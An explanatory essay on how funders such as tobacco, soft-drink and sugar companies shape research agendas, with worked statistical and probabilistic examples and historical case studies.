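# How sponsors shape which questions get researched

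## Three ways a sponsor can slant a body of research

Companies, governments and charities pay for most scientific research, which gives them some say over what researchers study. Usually this is harmless. A company with a new heart drug has to pay for trials of it, and doctors learn something from the results. It becomes a concern when a sponsor has a stake in the answer, as a cigarette maker does when it funds research on lung disease. Some scientists slant their findings to suit a sponsor. But a sponsor can also change what a whole field seems to show without altering any findings, by deciding which questions researchers take up.

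Suspicion of sponsors rests largely on the funding effect, the observed association between who pays for a study and whether its results or conclusions favour the payer. Social scientists noticed it in the mid-1980s, when they compared studies of related drugs and found that the outcomes correlated with the source of funding. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review of 75 papers, measured the effect for drugs and medical devices. Studies with company sponsors had favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. This association is easily mistaken for causation. Krimsky's *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) described the funding effect as an outcome in which sponsorship "influences" findings. His later article, *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias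 Research?* (2012), more carefully uses the term for a correlation, which people often attribute to bias.

The correlation between sponsorship and favorable results would look much the same whether sponsors pressured researchers, hired researchers who already agreed with them, or paid only for comparisons that their product was likely to win. Asking how the field would differ without the sponsor helps to tell these apart.

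### What would differ without the sponsor?

A sponsor exercises influence when its money or pressure changes what a given researcher finds, concludes or publishes on a given question. Lisa Bero, who studies research bias at the University of Colorado, described some clear cases at a workshop whose proceedings appeared as the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). In one, seven of 19 company-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published. Bero and her collaborators also found instances where a statistically significant outcome had replaced the main outcome that the researchers had named in advance.

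A sponsor can slant a body of research by withholding finished studies, even if nobody alters the data. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) describe selective publication as half of the tobacco industry's strategy, which was to fund more research and then publish only some of the results. Steering the research questions also leaves gaps in the literature, but only a withheld study has results that a court or a persistent reviewer may uncover.

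The other half of the tobacco strategy was to promote and share independent research that already suited the industry. This is selection, in which a sponsor funds or promotes researchers whose existing views or methods suit it. Each of them would give the same answer without the sponsor, but the mix of researchers on the question would be different, and some of the prominent ones would get less attention.

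Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how drug companies slanted cardiology research by seeking out researchers whose views already suited them. Doctors once widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs because they believed that suppressing irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, was cautious about it, and the research team around Harvard tested drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth was more enthusiastic and judged the drugs by how well they suppressed irregular beats. Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth, and when they convened a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs, they arranged for him to chair it. His views did not change after he began working with industry. Holman and Bruner write that the companies "did not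 need to corrupt a single individual". In the paper's formal model, a research community drifts the same way even when all its members are honest.

Agenda-setting is when a sponsor changes which questions, comparisons, outcomes or scenarios researchers study, without changing the answers. At the workshop, Bero gave the example of nutrition, where studies funded by the food industry are more likely to examine single nutrients and other minor components than whole diets. A company can adjust a nutrient in its product and advertise the change, but it makes no direct profit from a dietary pattern. The nutrient studies may all be sound. In a scoping review, Bero and her colleagues reported that sponsors' research agendas rarely align with public health questions.

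Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, comes close to applying this test to real publications. Rao studied food groups usually thought of as healthy, and asked whether industry picks topics that are likely to turn out well and, separately, whether industry-funded papers are more positive than other papers on the same topic. Rao found little sign that industry picked topics for their positive outcomes, although it tended to avoid topics unrelated to health. Within a topic, industry-funded research was 4.1% more positive. The choice of topic cannot explain that gap, but influence or selection could. The topics may also have been too coarse, because two papers on the same food can still measure different things or compare the food with different alternatives.

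### The choices inside a question

A study's endpoint is the outcome researchers choose to measure, such as heart attacks within six years. Its comparator is what they test a treatment against, such as a placebo, a rival drug or a particular dose. In *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies* (2005), Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, gives the example of testing a new drug against too low a dose of a competitor's.

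Framing is how someone poses a problem, including which causes and remedies they consider. Research funded by the gambling industry tends to emphasise the psychological or genetic traits of addicted gamblers, which focuses attention on the gambler rather than the games. A scenario is a set of assumptions about the future used to run a model. An estimate of flood damage that assumes two degrees of warming, for example, holds only if the world warms by about that much.

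### Why the borders blur

A sponsor who chooses a study's endpoint is choosing part of the research question, and that choice can also determine the answer. In the antiarrhythmic case, researchers could show within days or weeks that a drug suppressed irregular heartbeats, but showing that it kept patients alive would have taken years and cost far more. The drugs looked effective by the quicker measure. When a randomised trial finally tested whether they prevented heart attacks, it found that they greatly increased the odds of dying. Many industry-funded researchers played leading roles in that trial, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that money had corrupted them.

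Whether this was agenda-setting or influence depends on how one words the question. It was agenda-setting if the question was "Does this drug suppress arrhythmias?", because the answer was correct and the companies only paid for that question in preference to others. But if the question was "Does this drug help heart patients?", the answer was wrong and the companies' money helped to produce it, which is influence. The "what would differ" test therefore gives a clear result only when one specifies exactly which question is held fixed. This is also how agenda-setting alone can create a funding effect. Smith thinks that drug companies mostly get the results they want by asking the "right" questions rather than by fiddling the results, which would be cruder and which peer reviewers might catch.

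Paying people according to what they work on also blurs the line between selection and agenda-setting. A company that funded Morganroth was backing a researcher whose method suited it, and the same grant raised the share of studies that measured irregular heartbeats rather than survival. According to Holman and Bruner, suppression of irregular heartbeats slowly became the default measure even among researchers with no industry money, so the funding changed the field's questions well beyond the researchers the companies had picked.

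Robert Winkle's case is even harder to classify. He too had been enthusiastic about the drugs, and companies funded him until he identified potentially deadly side effects and began to investigate more rigorously. Then they cancelled his contracts. This was selection by the definition above, because the companies didn't change what Winkle found. But a younger colleague may well have learned from this which findings are good for a career, which starts to look like influence.

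### An invented example with two outcomes

Pure agenda-setting is easiest to see with made-up numbers. The following is an illustration and describes no real product.

Suppose a product has a true benefit of 2 units on outcome A and a true harm of 5 units on outcome B. A unit matters equally on either outcome, so the product does more harm than good. Researchers study each outcome in a trial with two groups, or arms, only one of which gets the product. Individual results vary a lot, with a standard deviation of 50 units.

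The estimate from such a trial is the difference between the averages of the two arms. It will differ from the true effect by chance, and the standard error measures how large that error typically is. With n people per arm, each average has a variance of 50²/n. The two variances add, so the standard error of the difference is 50 × √(2/n). By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when it lies more than about two standard errors from zero.

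Now suppose researchers have 22,000 people per arm to divide between studies of the two outcomes. They can split them evenly, or a sponsor can steer nearly all of them towards studies of A.

| Allocation | Outcome | People per arm | Standard error | True effect | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | A | 11,000 | 0.67 | benefit of 2 | 3.0 |
| Even split | B | 11,000 | 0.67 | harm of 5 | 7.4 |
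| Steered | A | 21,800 | 0.48 | benefit of 2 | 4.2 |
| Steered | B | 200 | 5.0 | harm of 5 | 1.0 |

With the even split, both effects show up, and the harm is clear. With the steered split, the evidence for the benefit is stronger, but the harm is hard to distinguish from chance. With 200 people per arm, only about one trial in six would find a significant harm on B, and roughly as many would show an apparent benefit. Most readers of the B trial would report "no significant harm".

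Nobody has cheated. The total effort is the same, both trials are reported in full, and every estimate is unbiased, meaning that if researchers repeated the trial many times, the average of their estimates would equal the true effect. But the extra people on A only cut the standard error there from 0.67 to 0.48, while their absence from B raised the standard error there more than sevenfold. The resulting literature firmly establishes a benefit and fails to establish any harm, even though the product hurts people on balance.

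The example depends on the sponsor moving people off B. If it had paid for 10,800 more people per arm on A and left the 11,000 on B alone, the harm would still be 7.4 standard errors from zero. Additional funding that displaces no other studies may still draw attention towards A, but it doesn't remove the evidence about B.

A finding of "no significant harm" does not mean "no harm". If the small trial's estimate happened to match the truth exactly, its 95% confidence interval would run from a harm of about 15 units to a benefit of about 5, and the proper conclusion would be that nobody knows whether there is harm. Even experts don't always put it that way. When the Cochrane reviewers compared results on harms between company-sponsored studies and others, they got a ratio of 1.37. This is larger than the 1.27 for efficacy, but it came from only four papers and its interval ran from 0.64 to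 2.93. They graded this evidence as very low quality, yet still described the harms results as "similar". Even careful readers of the invented trials would be left uncertain, whereas an even split would have given them a clear warning. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) go further in *Industrial Distraction*, arguing that accurate, often high-quality research can mislead even fully rational readers.

### Bias in a study and slant in a literature

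At the National Academies workshop, Bero defined bias as a systematic error, or deviation from the truth, in the results of a study. Neither invented trial is biased in this sense. Each trial's answer is sound, but together the two give readers a false picture because of the mix of questions. Here, "slant" refers to this problem and "bias" to faults within a study.

Not everyone uses the words this way. Reutlinger (2020), for example, mentions the choice of topic as a possible further type of sponsorship bias. De Melo-Martín (2019), in *The commercialization of the biomedical sciences*, objects to calling a sponsor's effect on the agenda "bias", partly because no agenda is epistemically correct for a particular piece of research. A trial of outcome A isn't wrong because it didn't test outcome B. But de Melo-Martín allows in a note that the word could fit a whole field that fails to give an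 encompassing view of what it studies. That concession seems to cover most of what worries critics of sponsors. Bravo and Elliott, in *Industry-Funded Science and Its Consequences for Reproducibility*, similarly distinguish what sponsorship does to individual studies from what it does to the literature and the research community.

The distinction matters because most quality control works on one study at a time. Reviewers who assess a trial's risk of bias check, for example, how the researchers assigned people to treatments, who knew which treatment people were getting, and how many people dropped out. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between company-sponsored studies and others on almost all of these measures. The company-sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in the trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. The reviewers still found a funding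 effect, and they concluded that standard assessments could not explain it.

We would expect that if sponsors influenced research mainly by choosing the questions, but it doesn't prove that they do. Conclusions also matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies, which suggests some direct influence on the writing.

Checks on finished studies also come late. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) lists nine steps at which industry can affect health research, and the choice of question is the first. Smith admits that it took him almost 25 years at the *BMJ* to see what was going on, because an editor may see only one of a great many related studies, and that study is usually well done. A referee could criticise the invented trial of outcome B for being small but would find no fault with the trial of outcome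 A. Somebody would have to compare the two and ask why one was more than a hundred times the size of the other.

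## Tobacco and soft drinks: paying for research on other causes

Companies seldom tell outsiders why they paid for one study and not another. Tobacco is an exception, because decades of lawsuits have forced cigarette makers to hand over their private records. Historians can use these records to compare the research that companies paid for with what they privately said it was for. *INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026) describes an AI tool for searching several archives of this kind, one of which holds some 150 million pages from tobacco and other industries.

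### A research body founded as public relations

In December 1953, after a prominent study had linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel and began a joint campaign to deny the link. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* reports that John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, convinced them it was better to support science than to shun it. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which later became the Council for Tobacco Research. Hill's firm ran the committee for its first few years. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) quotes a memo in which the firm described the "underlying purpose" of any activity at that stage as "reassurance of the public" and said people should know that weighty scientific opinion held that there was no proof that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

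The tobacco committee had a model in the research foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943. In 1954 the committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

Despite these origins, the Council's main programme looked much like any other science funder's. Outside scientists applied for grants, and a board of prominent researchers reviewed the applications. The Council promised grantees complete scientific freedom and encouraged them to publish. By 1994 it had given 1,038 researchers more than $243 million. Robert Proctor, a historian of science at Stanford, gives a larger figure in *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda*, a conversation with Peter Galison. He says $450 million passed through the Council between 1954 and the 1990s and supported over 7,000 papers.

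The two sums are hard to reconcile. The Council awarded $19.5 million in grants in 1994 and stopped funding research in 1999, so five more years at the same rate would bring the first total to only about $340 million. Proctor may be counting contracts and running costs as well as grants. He also has a side in the dispute, since he and Akselrad disclose that he testifies as an expert witness against cigarette makers. But the journalists at *Science*, who interviewed scores of researchers on both sides, agree with him on what the money was spent on, which matters most here.

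### What the Council paid for

The Council said it sponsored research into "questions of tobacco use and health", but according to Science, most of its grants had little obvious connection to the health effects of smoking. Many went to basic questions in biology, such as how cells regulate their genes, how receptors work and what oncogenes (genes that can help turn a cell cancerous) do. Proctor lists virology, genetics, biochemistry and immunology as the main fields. He says the Council also funded research on harms from radon, carpet fumes, exposures at work and inherited predispositions.

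Research on radon and research on oncogenes would have helped the tobacco industry in different ways. Radon is a rival explanation to smoking. If a man with lung cancer lives in a house full of radon, the radon may have caused the cancer. A mutated oncogene isn't a rival, because it is a step between some cause and a tumour, and cigarette smoke may have caused the mutation. Proctor describes research on oncogenes as focusing on proximate rather than ultimate causes.

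Funding research on oncogenes could still help a cigarette maker, because it made the cause of cancer look like an open question. Richard Daynard, a law professor, told *Science* that grants let the companies point to all the money they were spending to find out whether tobacco causes cancer. In 1994 a committee at Massachusetts General Hospital objected that companies named the Council's board members and grant recipients when defending themselves against wrongful death suits. The committee thought this implied that those scientists saw a need for more research on whether tobacco causes disease.

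Much of the science was very good. By Proctor's count, scientists with Council grants went on to win at least ten Nobel Prizes. One of the companies, R. J. Reynolds, separately paid for almost all of Stanley Prusiner's research on prions, the infectious proteins for which he won the prize in 1997. Proctor calls this good research too, but he objects to the slant of the funded research as a whole.

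According to a briefing by the Academic Senate, a faculty body at the University of California, San Francisco, many tobacco-sponsored studies on the risks of active and passive smoking were not of high quality, and the industry's better research looked at other substances. The industry may well have used influence or selection on the questions closest to its product and agenda-setting everywhere else.

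Companies also publicised other causes of lung disease directly. The philosophers O'Connor and Freeborn report in *Industrial Distraction* that the industry promoted research on air pollution, coal smoke and even early marriage. In 1986, when scientists were beginning to agree that second-hand smoke was dangerous, the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, published a pamphlet listing many other things that might be harming the lungs of smokers' spouses, including pesticides, household chemicals and insect products.

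### How the topics were chosen

Proctor quotes internal records that describe the Council as a "front", a "shield" and "a successful defensive operation". These words are good evidence of what the companies thought the Council was for, but weaker evidence of how it came to fund so little research on smoking, because the people who chose which applications to fund deny that anyone pressured them.

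Manfred Karnovsky, a Harvard biochemist who sat on the board for ten years, told Science that undue pressure had never come up. Peter Vogt, who studied cancer viruses, compared the board to a review panel at the National Institutes of Health and said it was as clean as any he had served on. Harmon McAllister, who became the Council's scientific director in 1991, later testified for the tobacco companies. He said in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D* that he had the authority to decide which grants to fund, based on the board's evaluations.

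They may all be telling the truth. Of the board members whom *Science* quoted, one was a biochemist, one worked on cancer viruses and one studied enzymes called protein kinases. Two of the grant recipients said they had applied because they respected scientists on the board. A panel like this, choosing the best work from applicants like these, would mostly fund molecular biology, even without instructions from tobacco executives, so choosing the panel largely determined the topics. This is an inference from a handful of people, but it would explain how the board could feel free while the Council as a whole avoided studying cigarettes. It also fits Proctor's view that the bias was "built in to the selection of problems in the first place".

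Lawyers were more directly involved in other parts of the industry's research. The Council ran a smaller set of "special projects" by contract, outside the usual grant reviews. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the federal judge Gladys Kessler (2006) discussed these as research that the companies' "executives and lawyers" directed. The UCSF Academic Senate likewise reports that lawyers, not scientific boards, controlled many of the grants from the industry's research councils and awarded them specifically to promote "controversies".

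In 1997 the Center for Indoor Air Research, a sister body that worked on second-hand smoke and other issues, drafted a document on why it should fund work on asthma and allergies. *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Respond to Smoke-Free Policies in Multi-Unit Housing*, an analysis of the industry's records, quotes two of the reasons: asthma was increasing, especially in inner cities, and it could be fatal. A public health charity could have given the same reasons, but Philip Morris was then using studies to argue that damp homes, infections, heredity and gas cooking could explain children's breathing problems, so research on causes of asthma other than smoke would be useful to it. The analysis concluded that the Center was following the same strategy.

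The Council mostly left results alone. According to Proctor, it told scientists to publish whatever they wanted, and he calls the few studies that did look at harm from tobacco "leakage". In 1979 Gary Friedman, an epidemiologist funded by the Council, published a study showing that smokers had higher rates of heart disease than nonsmokers. The Council didn't stop him, but it issued a press release claiming he had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman told *Science* that the release was inappropriate, though he thought one critic went too far in saying the Council had "trashed" him.

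A 1998 settlement ordered the companies to dissolve the Council, and Kessler's 2006 ruling barred them from re-creating it, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* describes. She made over 4,000 findings of fact and concluded that the companies had run an illegal racketeering enterprise, according to a later summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. She treated the Council's research as part of that enterprise, but the fraud she found was in what the companies told the public about smoking. Without those false statements, it is much less clear what grounds a court would have had for objecting to several thousand sound papers on cell biology.

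### Coca-Cola and exercise

Coca-Cola's use of exercise research is a purer example of that problem. Scientists had good evidence that sugary drinks contribute to weight gain, diabetes and heart disease, and policymakers were moving to regulate them. O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this made it hard for the company to deny the link outright. Instead, it paid for research on exercise. Some of the money went to the Global Energy Balance Network, a research group that promoted exercise as the best way to lose weight. Coca-Cola also publicised exercise research that it hadn't paid for.

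In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published a report on the company's role in this research. The worry is that so much attention to inactivity shifts the blame away from soda. The report did not allege fraud or suggest that the studies were bad, and exercise is good for people and worth studying.

O'Connor and Freeborn call this "industrial distraction": funding or publicising research, often accurate, that draws attention away from an industry's role in a harm. Proctor had earlier called it "distraction science". *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that most harms from industrial products come from both the product's design and the user's behaviour, so a company can play down its product's role by emphasising what users do. Emphasising exercise suits a soft drink maker particularly well because people can exercise more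 without giving up soda.

In 2018, Alice Fabbri, Taylor Holland and Lisa Bero tried to measure how far the company's research funding favoured exercise. They had first checked whether topics differed by funder in 213 trials and 121 observational studies of nutrition and obesity. They found no statistically significant difference, but so few papers disclosed food industry money that they could conclude little from the comparison. So, as they explain in *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, they started from the funders instead. They searched the websites of ten of the largest food and drink companies for research projects with university scientists, then looked for the papers from each project and recorded their topics.

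Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars gave enough detail to use. Their 37 projects led to 204 papers. Of these, 83 (40.7%) dealt with physical activity and 22 (10.8%) with highly processed foods, which both companies sell. Only four looked at dietary patterns. A paper could count under several topics.

Each company's research fitted its business more closely than the pooled figures show. Mars accounted for 24 of the papers. Of these, 23 were about nutrients, as one would expect from a company interested in the health effects of cocoa, and one was about physical activity. Coca-Cola accounted for the other 82 physical activity papers, about 46% of its 180.

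These figures describe what the companies paid for. They don't show how much exercise research there would have been without Coca-Cola, or whether its share was unusual, because Fabbri and colleagues had no comparison group of papers with other funders. The researchers also had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose, and they included any paper that seemed related to a listed project, even though about a third of the papers named no funder. Coca-Cola clearly spent heavily on exercise research, but this study can't show whether that spending changed what the field as a whole studied.

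### How confirming one cause weakens the case against another

O'Connor and Freeborn use probability theory to show why accurate research on exercise might help a soda company. Their basic idea is explaining away, which means that when one cause of a known effect is confirmed, it is rational to believe less strongly in another possible cause. For example, someone who can't stop sneezing may suspect a cold. If they learn that the pollen count is high, they have less reason to think they have a cold, even though pollen doesn't prevent colds.

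Suppose a perfectly rational person starts out 60% sure that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% sure that inactivity does. They treat these as separate questions, so learning the answer to one would not change their view of the other. They don't yet know whether obesity has risen. O'Connor and Freeborn assume that the chance of a rise is 0.9 if both are causes, 0.8 if only one is, and 0.1 if neither is.

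The person can work out how likely each combination is, and then multiply by the chance that it would produce a rise in obesity:

| Soda a cause? | Inactivity a cause? | Starting belief | Chance of a rise | Belief × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.216 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.288 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.128 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.024 |

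The last column adds up to 0.656, which is how likely the person thought a rise in obesity was before looking at the data. Then they learn that obesity has risen. Soda is a cause in the top two rows, which add up to 0.504, so their belief that soda is a cause should now be 0.504 ÷ 0.656, or about 0.77. Their belief that inactivity is a cause goes up too, from 0.4 to about 0.52. Both causes look more likely because a rise would have been surprising if neither were a cause.

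Next, good research confirms that inactivity is a cause. This rules out the two rows where it isn't, and leaves 0.216 and 0.128, which add up to 0.344. Soda is a cause only in the row with 0.216. The person's confidence that soda is a cause should fall to 0.216 ÷ 0.344, or about 0.63, even though they have made no mistake and learned nothing new about soda.

### How much blame the product can lose

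The fall from 0.77 to 0.63 takes some of the blame off soda, but 0.63 is still higher than the 0.6 the person started with.

Even when inactivity is a known cause, a rise in obesity is slightly more likely if soda is a cause as well (0.9 against 0.8), so the rise is still weak evidence that soda contributes. Confirming inactivity can remove most of the suspicion that the rise cast on soda, but whatever the exact numbers, it can't push suspicion below its starting point unless soda somehow makes obesity less likely.

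The effect also shrinks when the evidence against the product is already strong. If the person had started 95% sure that soda plays some part, the same steps would raise that to about 98% and then lower it to about 96%. This fits poorly with O'Connor and Freeborn's account of Coca-Cola, in which the company turned to distraction because the evidence on soda had become too strong to deny. By then, explaining away should hardly have affected a rational person's belief about soda, though it would have worked better earlier, while people were still unsure.

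A company might still persuade people that its product plays only a small part, and another version of O'Connor and Freeborn's model comes closer to this. The person is 80% sure that soda drinking is high and 80% sure that inactivity is common, but doesn't know how strongly each one acts. At first they use the same chances as before, which makes the overall chance of a rise in obesity 0.836. After seeing new research, they come to believe that inactivity alone would cause a rise with a chance of 0.9, and both together with a chance of 0.95. If they keep the overall chance at 0.836 and change nothing else, they can only adjust the chance that soda alone would cause a rise. The other three combinations now contribute 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.756, so the soda-only case must contribute the remaining 0.08. That case has a probability of 0.16, so the chance that soda alone would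 cause a rise has to fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

Soda loses much more of the blame here and ends well below where it started. But this result depends on keeping the overall chance of a rise in obesity fixed. A person who learns that inactivity is worse than they thought could just as well raise that chance to about 0.88 and leave soda at 0.8. O'Connor and Freeborn say in a note that the problem would have no single answer without assumptions like these.

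With smoking and asbestos, the opposite of explaining away can happen: learning that a lung cancer patient worked with asbestos can make it rational to be more confident that the patient smoked. The tobacco industry's research committee publicised the work of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who often testified that asbestos, not smoking, had caused patients' lung illnesses. By Proctor's rough figures, asbestos or smoking alone raises the risk of lung cancer about fivefold, and both together raise it about fiftyfold. Suppose half of asbestos workers smoke, and so do half of other people. Among lung cancer patients never exposed to asbestos, smokers would outnumber nonsmokers by five to one, so about 83% would be smokers. Among exposed patients, the ratio would be fifty to five, so about 91% would be smokers.

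O'Connor and Freeborn write that explaining away arises when two causes are independent, are the only possible causes, and each make the effect more likely. Asbestos and smoking can meet all three conditions without explaining each other away. The exact condition, which the paper gives in a footnote, is that the second cause must multiply the risk by less when the first is present than when it is absent. In the soda example, adding inactivity multiplies the chance of a rise by 8 without soda and by only 1.125 with it. On Proctor's figures, asbestos multiplies the risk by 5 in nonsmokers and by 10 in smokers. If the two risks simply multiplied, for a combined factor of 25 instead of 50, learning about asbestos would tell us nothing about smoking.

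By these figures, asbestos doesn't excuse a cigarette maker either. A smoker who works with asbestos has fifty times the normal risk, but would have only five times the normal risk without smoking. Avoiding asbestos instead would cut the risk by the same amount. Each industry could truthfully blame the other's product, yet removing either one would have prevented nine in ten of these cancers. If blaming asbestos swayed juries, it was probably because people often make the mistake of treating blame as a fixed amount to share out.

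O'Connor and Freeborn describe two related techniques. Companies can promote supposed remedies, as tobacco firms did with cigarette filters and the sugar industry did with research on a tooth decay vaccine. They can also draw attention to the harms of a policy they oppose, such as the economic costs of cutting emissions. Promoting remedies usually requires false or exaggerated claims, because a remedy that worked would remove the harm and leave nothing to distract from.

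### Can accurate research make people's beliefs worse?

One objection is that accurate research should make people's beliefs more accurate, whoever paid for it. If inactivity does contribute to obesity, someone who learns this understands the world better.

O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the supply of accurate research is lopsided, so people hear too much about the distracting cause and too little about the product. Companies also choose causes the public isn't yet thinking about, where new information will take the most blame off the product. The media often exaggerate what the studies found.

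I find this reply mostly convincing, but it relies on something outside the simple model. For someone who knows only that obesity has risen and that inactivity is a cause, 0.63 is the right probability that soda is a cause too. They haven't been misled, but they lack the research on soda. If soda is a cause and an equally good study had confirmed it, that probability would have risen to 1, with or without the exercise research. Most of the gap between their belief and the truth comes from the missing study.

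How Coca-Cola's grants might have done harm depends on why that study is missing. If the grants drew researchers away from work on soda, the company helped to create the gap. If they were additional funding, the harm would come from publicity taking up people's limited attention, which could still be serious. O'Connor and Freeborn cite experiments in which people came to believe a claim more strongly just because they had heard it repeatedly, so real audiences may be easier to distract than the rational person in the model.

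The sponsor's motives also don't affect the calculation. If a heart charity had paid for the same exercise studies, belief in soda as a cause would still have fallen from 0.77 to 0.63. O'Connor and Freeborn accept that scientists' values, journalists' incentives and social media algorithms can produce similar effects by accident. But a motive gives the sponsor a reason to keep funding research and to choose the topics that will shift the most blame away from its product.

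### Mainstream science and rival industries

The best defence of this kind of funding comes from the case of the sugar industry. In the mid-twentieth century it paid for research on the link between dietary fat and heart disease, and critics have since accused it of diverting attention from sugar. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed this in 2018. O'Connor and Freeborn report that they argued the industry had funded mainstream researchers doing high-quality work, and that there was little evidence the money had directly affected the research. While the sugar industry was funding research on fat, groups connected to fatty foods, including the British Egg Marketing Board and the National Dairy Council, were funding research on the link between sugar and heart disease. Both sides backed scientists who were already studying the cause that suited the funder.

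This is a good answer to the charge that the sugar industry corrupted nutrition science, but only a partial one to the charge that it shifted the research agenda, because a company can change what a field studies by giving more money to excellent mainstream scientists. If those scientists were already studying fat, though, the industry's grants may have changed little. Finding out would require comparing the amount of research on fat and sugar with what the same scientists would have done with other funders' money.

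Competition between industries could also make the research agenda less lopsided. When sugar producers pay for research on fat and egg producers pay for research on sugar, a reader who follows both learns about two real causes. Proctor says that cigarette makers also funded Ancel Keys on cholesterol and Hans Selye on stress, and that this is "in no small part" why people today think of these as causes of heart disease. That is a strong claim, and he doesn't say how much of the research other funders paid for.

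But the balance depends on who has money and something to gain. Egg producers can profit from a study that blames sugar, but research on dietary patterns has no obvious industry sponsor.

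## Public programmes: tooth decay and cannabis

Public research agendas can be lopsided too, even though public funders have nothing to sell and seem the natural choice to fund questions that no industry wants to pay for. Around 1970, the American sugar industry supplied much of the wording for a government plan to wipe out tooth decay. No outside interest had to skew the agenda for American cannabis research, because its largest funder is a public institute that exists to study drug abuse.

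### What the sugar industry accepted, and what it funded

The sugar industry knew by 1950 that its product damaged teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, by Cristin Kearns, Stanton Glantz and Laura Schmidt, traces the industry's response, mainly through the papers of a chemist who had sat on its scientific advisory board. In its 1950 annual report, the industry's Sugar Research Foundation acknowledged evidence that sugar played a part in decay, and said that, until recently, most dentists had thought the only practical way to control decay was to eat less carbohydrate, particularly sugar. The foundation aimed to control it "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

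In 1966 the director of the National Institute of Dental Research told President Lyndon Johnson that a decade of faster research could make it possible to virtually eradicate tooth decay. His proposal grew into the National Caries Program ("caries" means tooth decay). The institute's scientists had singled out a bacterium that turns sucrose, or table sugar, into sticky substances called dextrans, which help it cling to teeth. Robert Stephan, another scientist at the institute, was developing an animal test to rank everyday foods and drinks by how much decay they caused. Foods containing sucrose were likely to rank near the top.

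From 1967 to 1970 the foundation put $12,000 into Project 269, a British attempt to make sugar less harmful to teeth. Chocolate and confectionery companies paid most of the project's budget of $120,000 a year. Its leader, Bertram Cohen of the Royal College of Surgeons of England, worked with monkeys on a vaccine against decay and on dextranase, an enzyme that breaks up the dextrans in plaque and that people might one day sprinkle on desserts with their sugar. Neither idea was obviously unreasonable, since the public institute had looked into both. But the institute's vaccine had failed in hamsters, and by 1962 its scientists were suggesting that controlling decay would take a different approach.

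### How the industry reached the planners

In 1968 the foundation reorganised as the International Sugar Research Foundation and moved from New York to Bethesda, Maryland, near the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the parent body of the dental institute. Its new president, Philip Ross, had once headed the dental institute's research grants section. In September 1969 Richard Greulich, the scientific director of the institute's in-house research, previewed the institute's priorities at a foundation symposium. The next month Ross convened a panel to advise the foundation on decay research, and eight of the nine members of the institute's steering committee sat on it. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done the research that identified sucrose as the worst cause of decay.

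Late that year the foundation sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute published its first call for proposals in 1971. Kearns and colleagues compared the two documents line by line and found that 78% of the foundation's report had reappeared in the call. The reused text made up 110 of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, or 40%. About a third of those 110 lines were word for word and the rest were close paraphrase, so roughly one in seven of the 274 lines was an exact copy.

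### The missing test

The call for research covered dextranase, a vaccine, fluoride treatments, dental sealants, and food additives that might make sugar less harmful. It did not include a standard test for ranking foods by how much decay they cause.

The institute had discussed this test before leaving it out of the call. In March 1970, about a year before the call came out, it held a workshop on foods and decay, where Basil Bibby, a member of the steering committee, reviewed 12 possible methods. He wanted a quick, cheap one so that someone could warn parents about the worst snacks. The participants disagreed about which method was best, but nobody argued against developing one.

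Bibby wrote in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on how much decay different foods cause, compared with hundreds of generous awards for work that seemed more scientific. He said that because the institute was the country's main funder of dental research, no American research group had enough money to study the question properly. This resembles the invented example of the two trials, in which the evidence of harm was weak because so little effort went into looking for it.

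The institute finally began work on an animal test in 1977, though the American Dental Association's health foundation paid for most of the research. By then, regulators had a use for such a test. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting adverts to children for foods that cause decay, and in 1980 federal health officials proposed banning such foods from schools. Lobbying was a major reason both proposals failed, but people also cited the lack of a standard test. Experts agreed on one in 1985, but only for supporting claims that a food was safe for teeth.

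### Would the plan have been different without the industry?

*The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity*, a later history that is highly critical of fluoridation, says the industry "essentially ghost-wrote" much of the programme's agenda. That is a fair description of the wording, but it fits the decisions less well. At the September 1969 symposium, before the foundation had submitted anything, Greulich said that cutting out sucrose would work in theory but was "not practical as a public health measure". The steering committee also settled on much the same priorities in October. Nearly all its members advised the foundation that month, so the foundation's report may partly have repeated the committee's own views.

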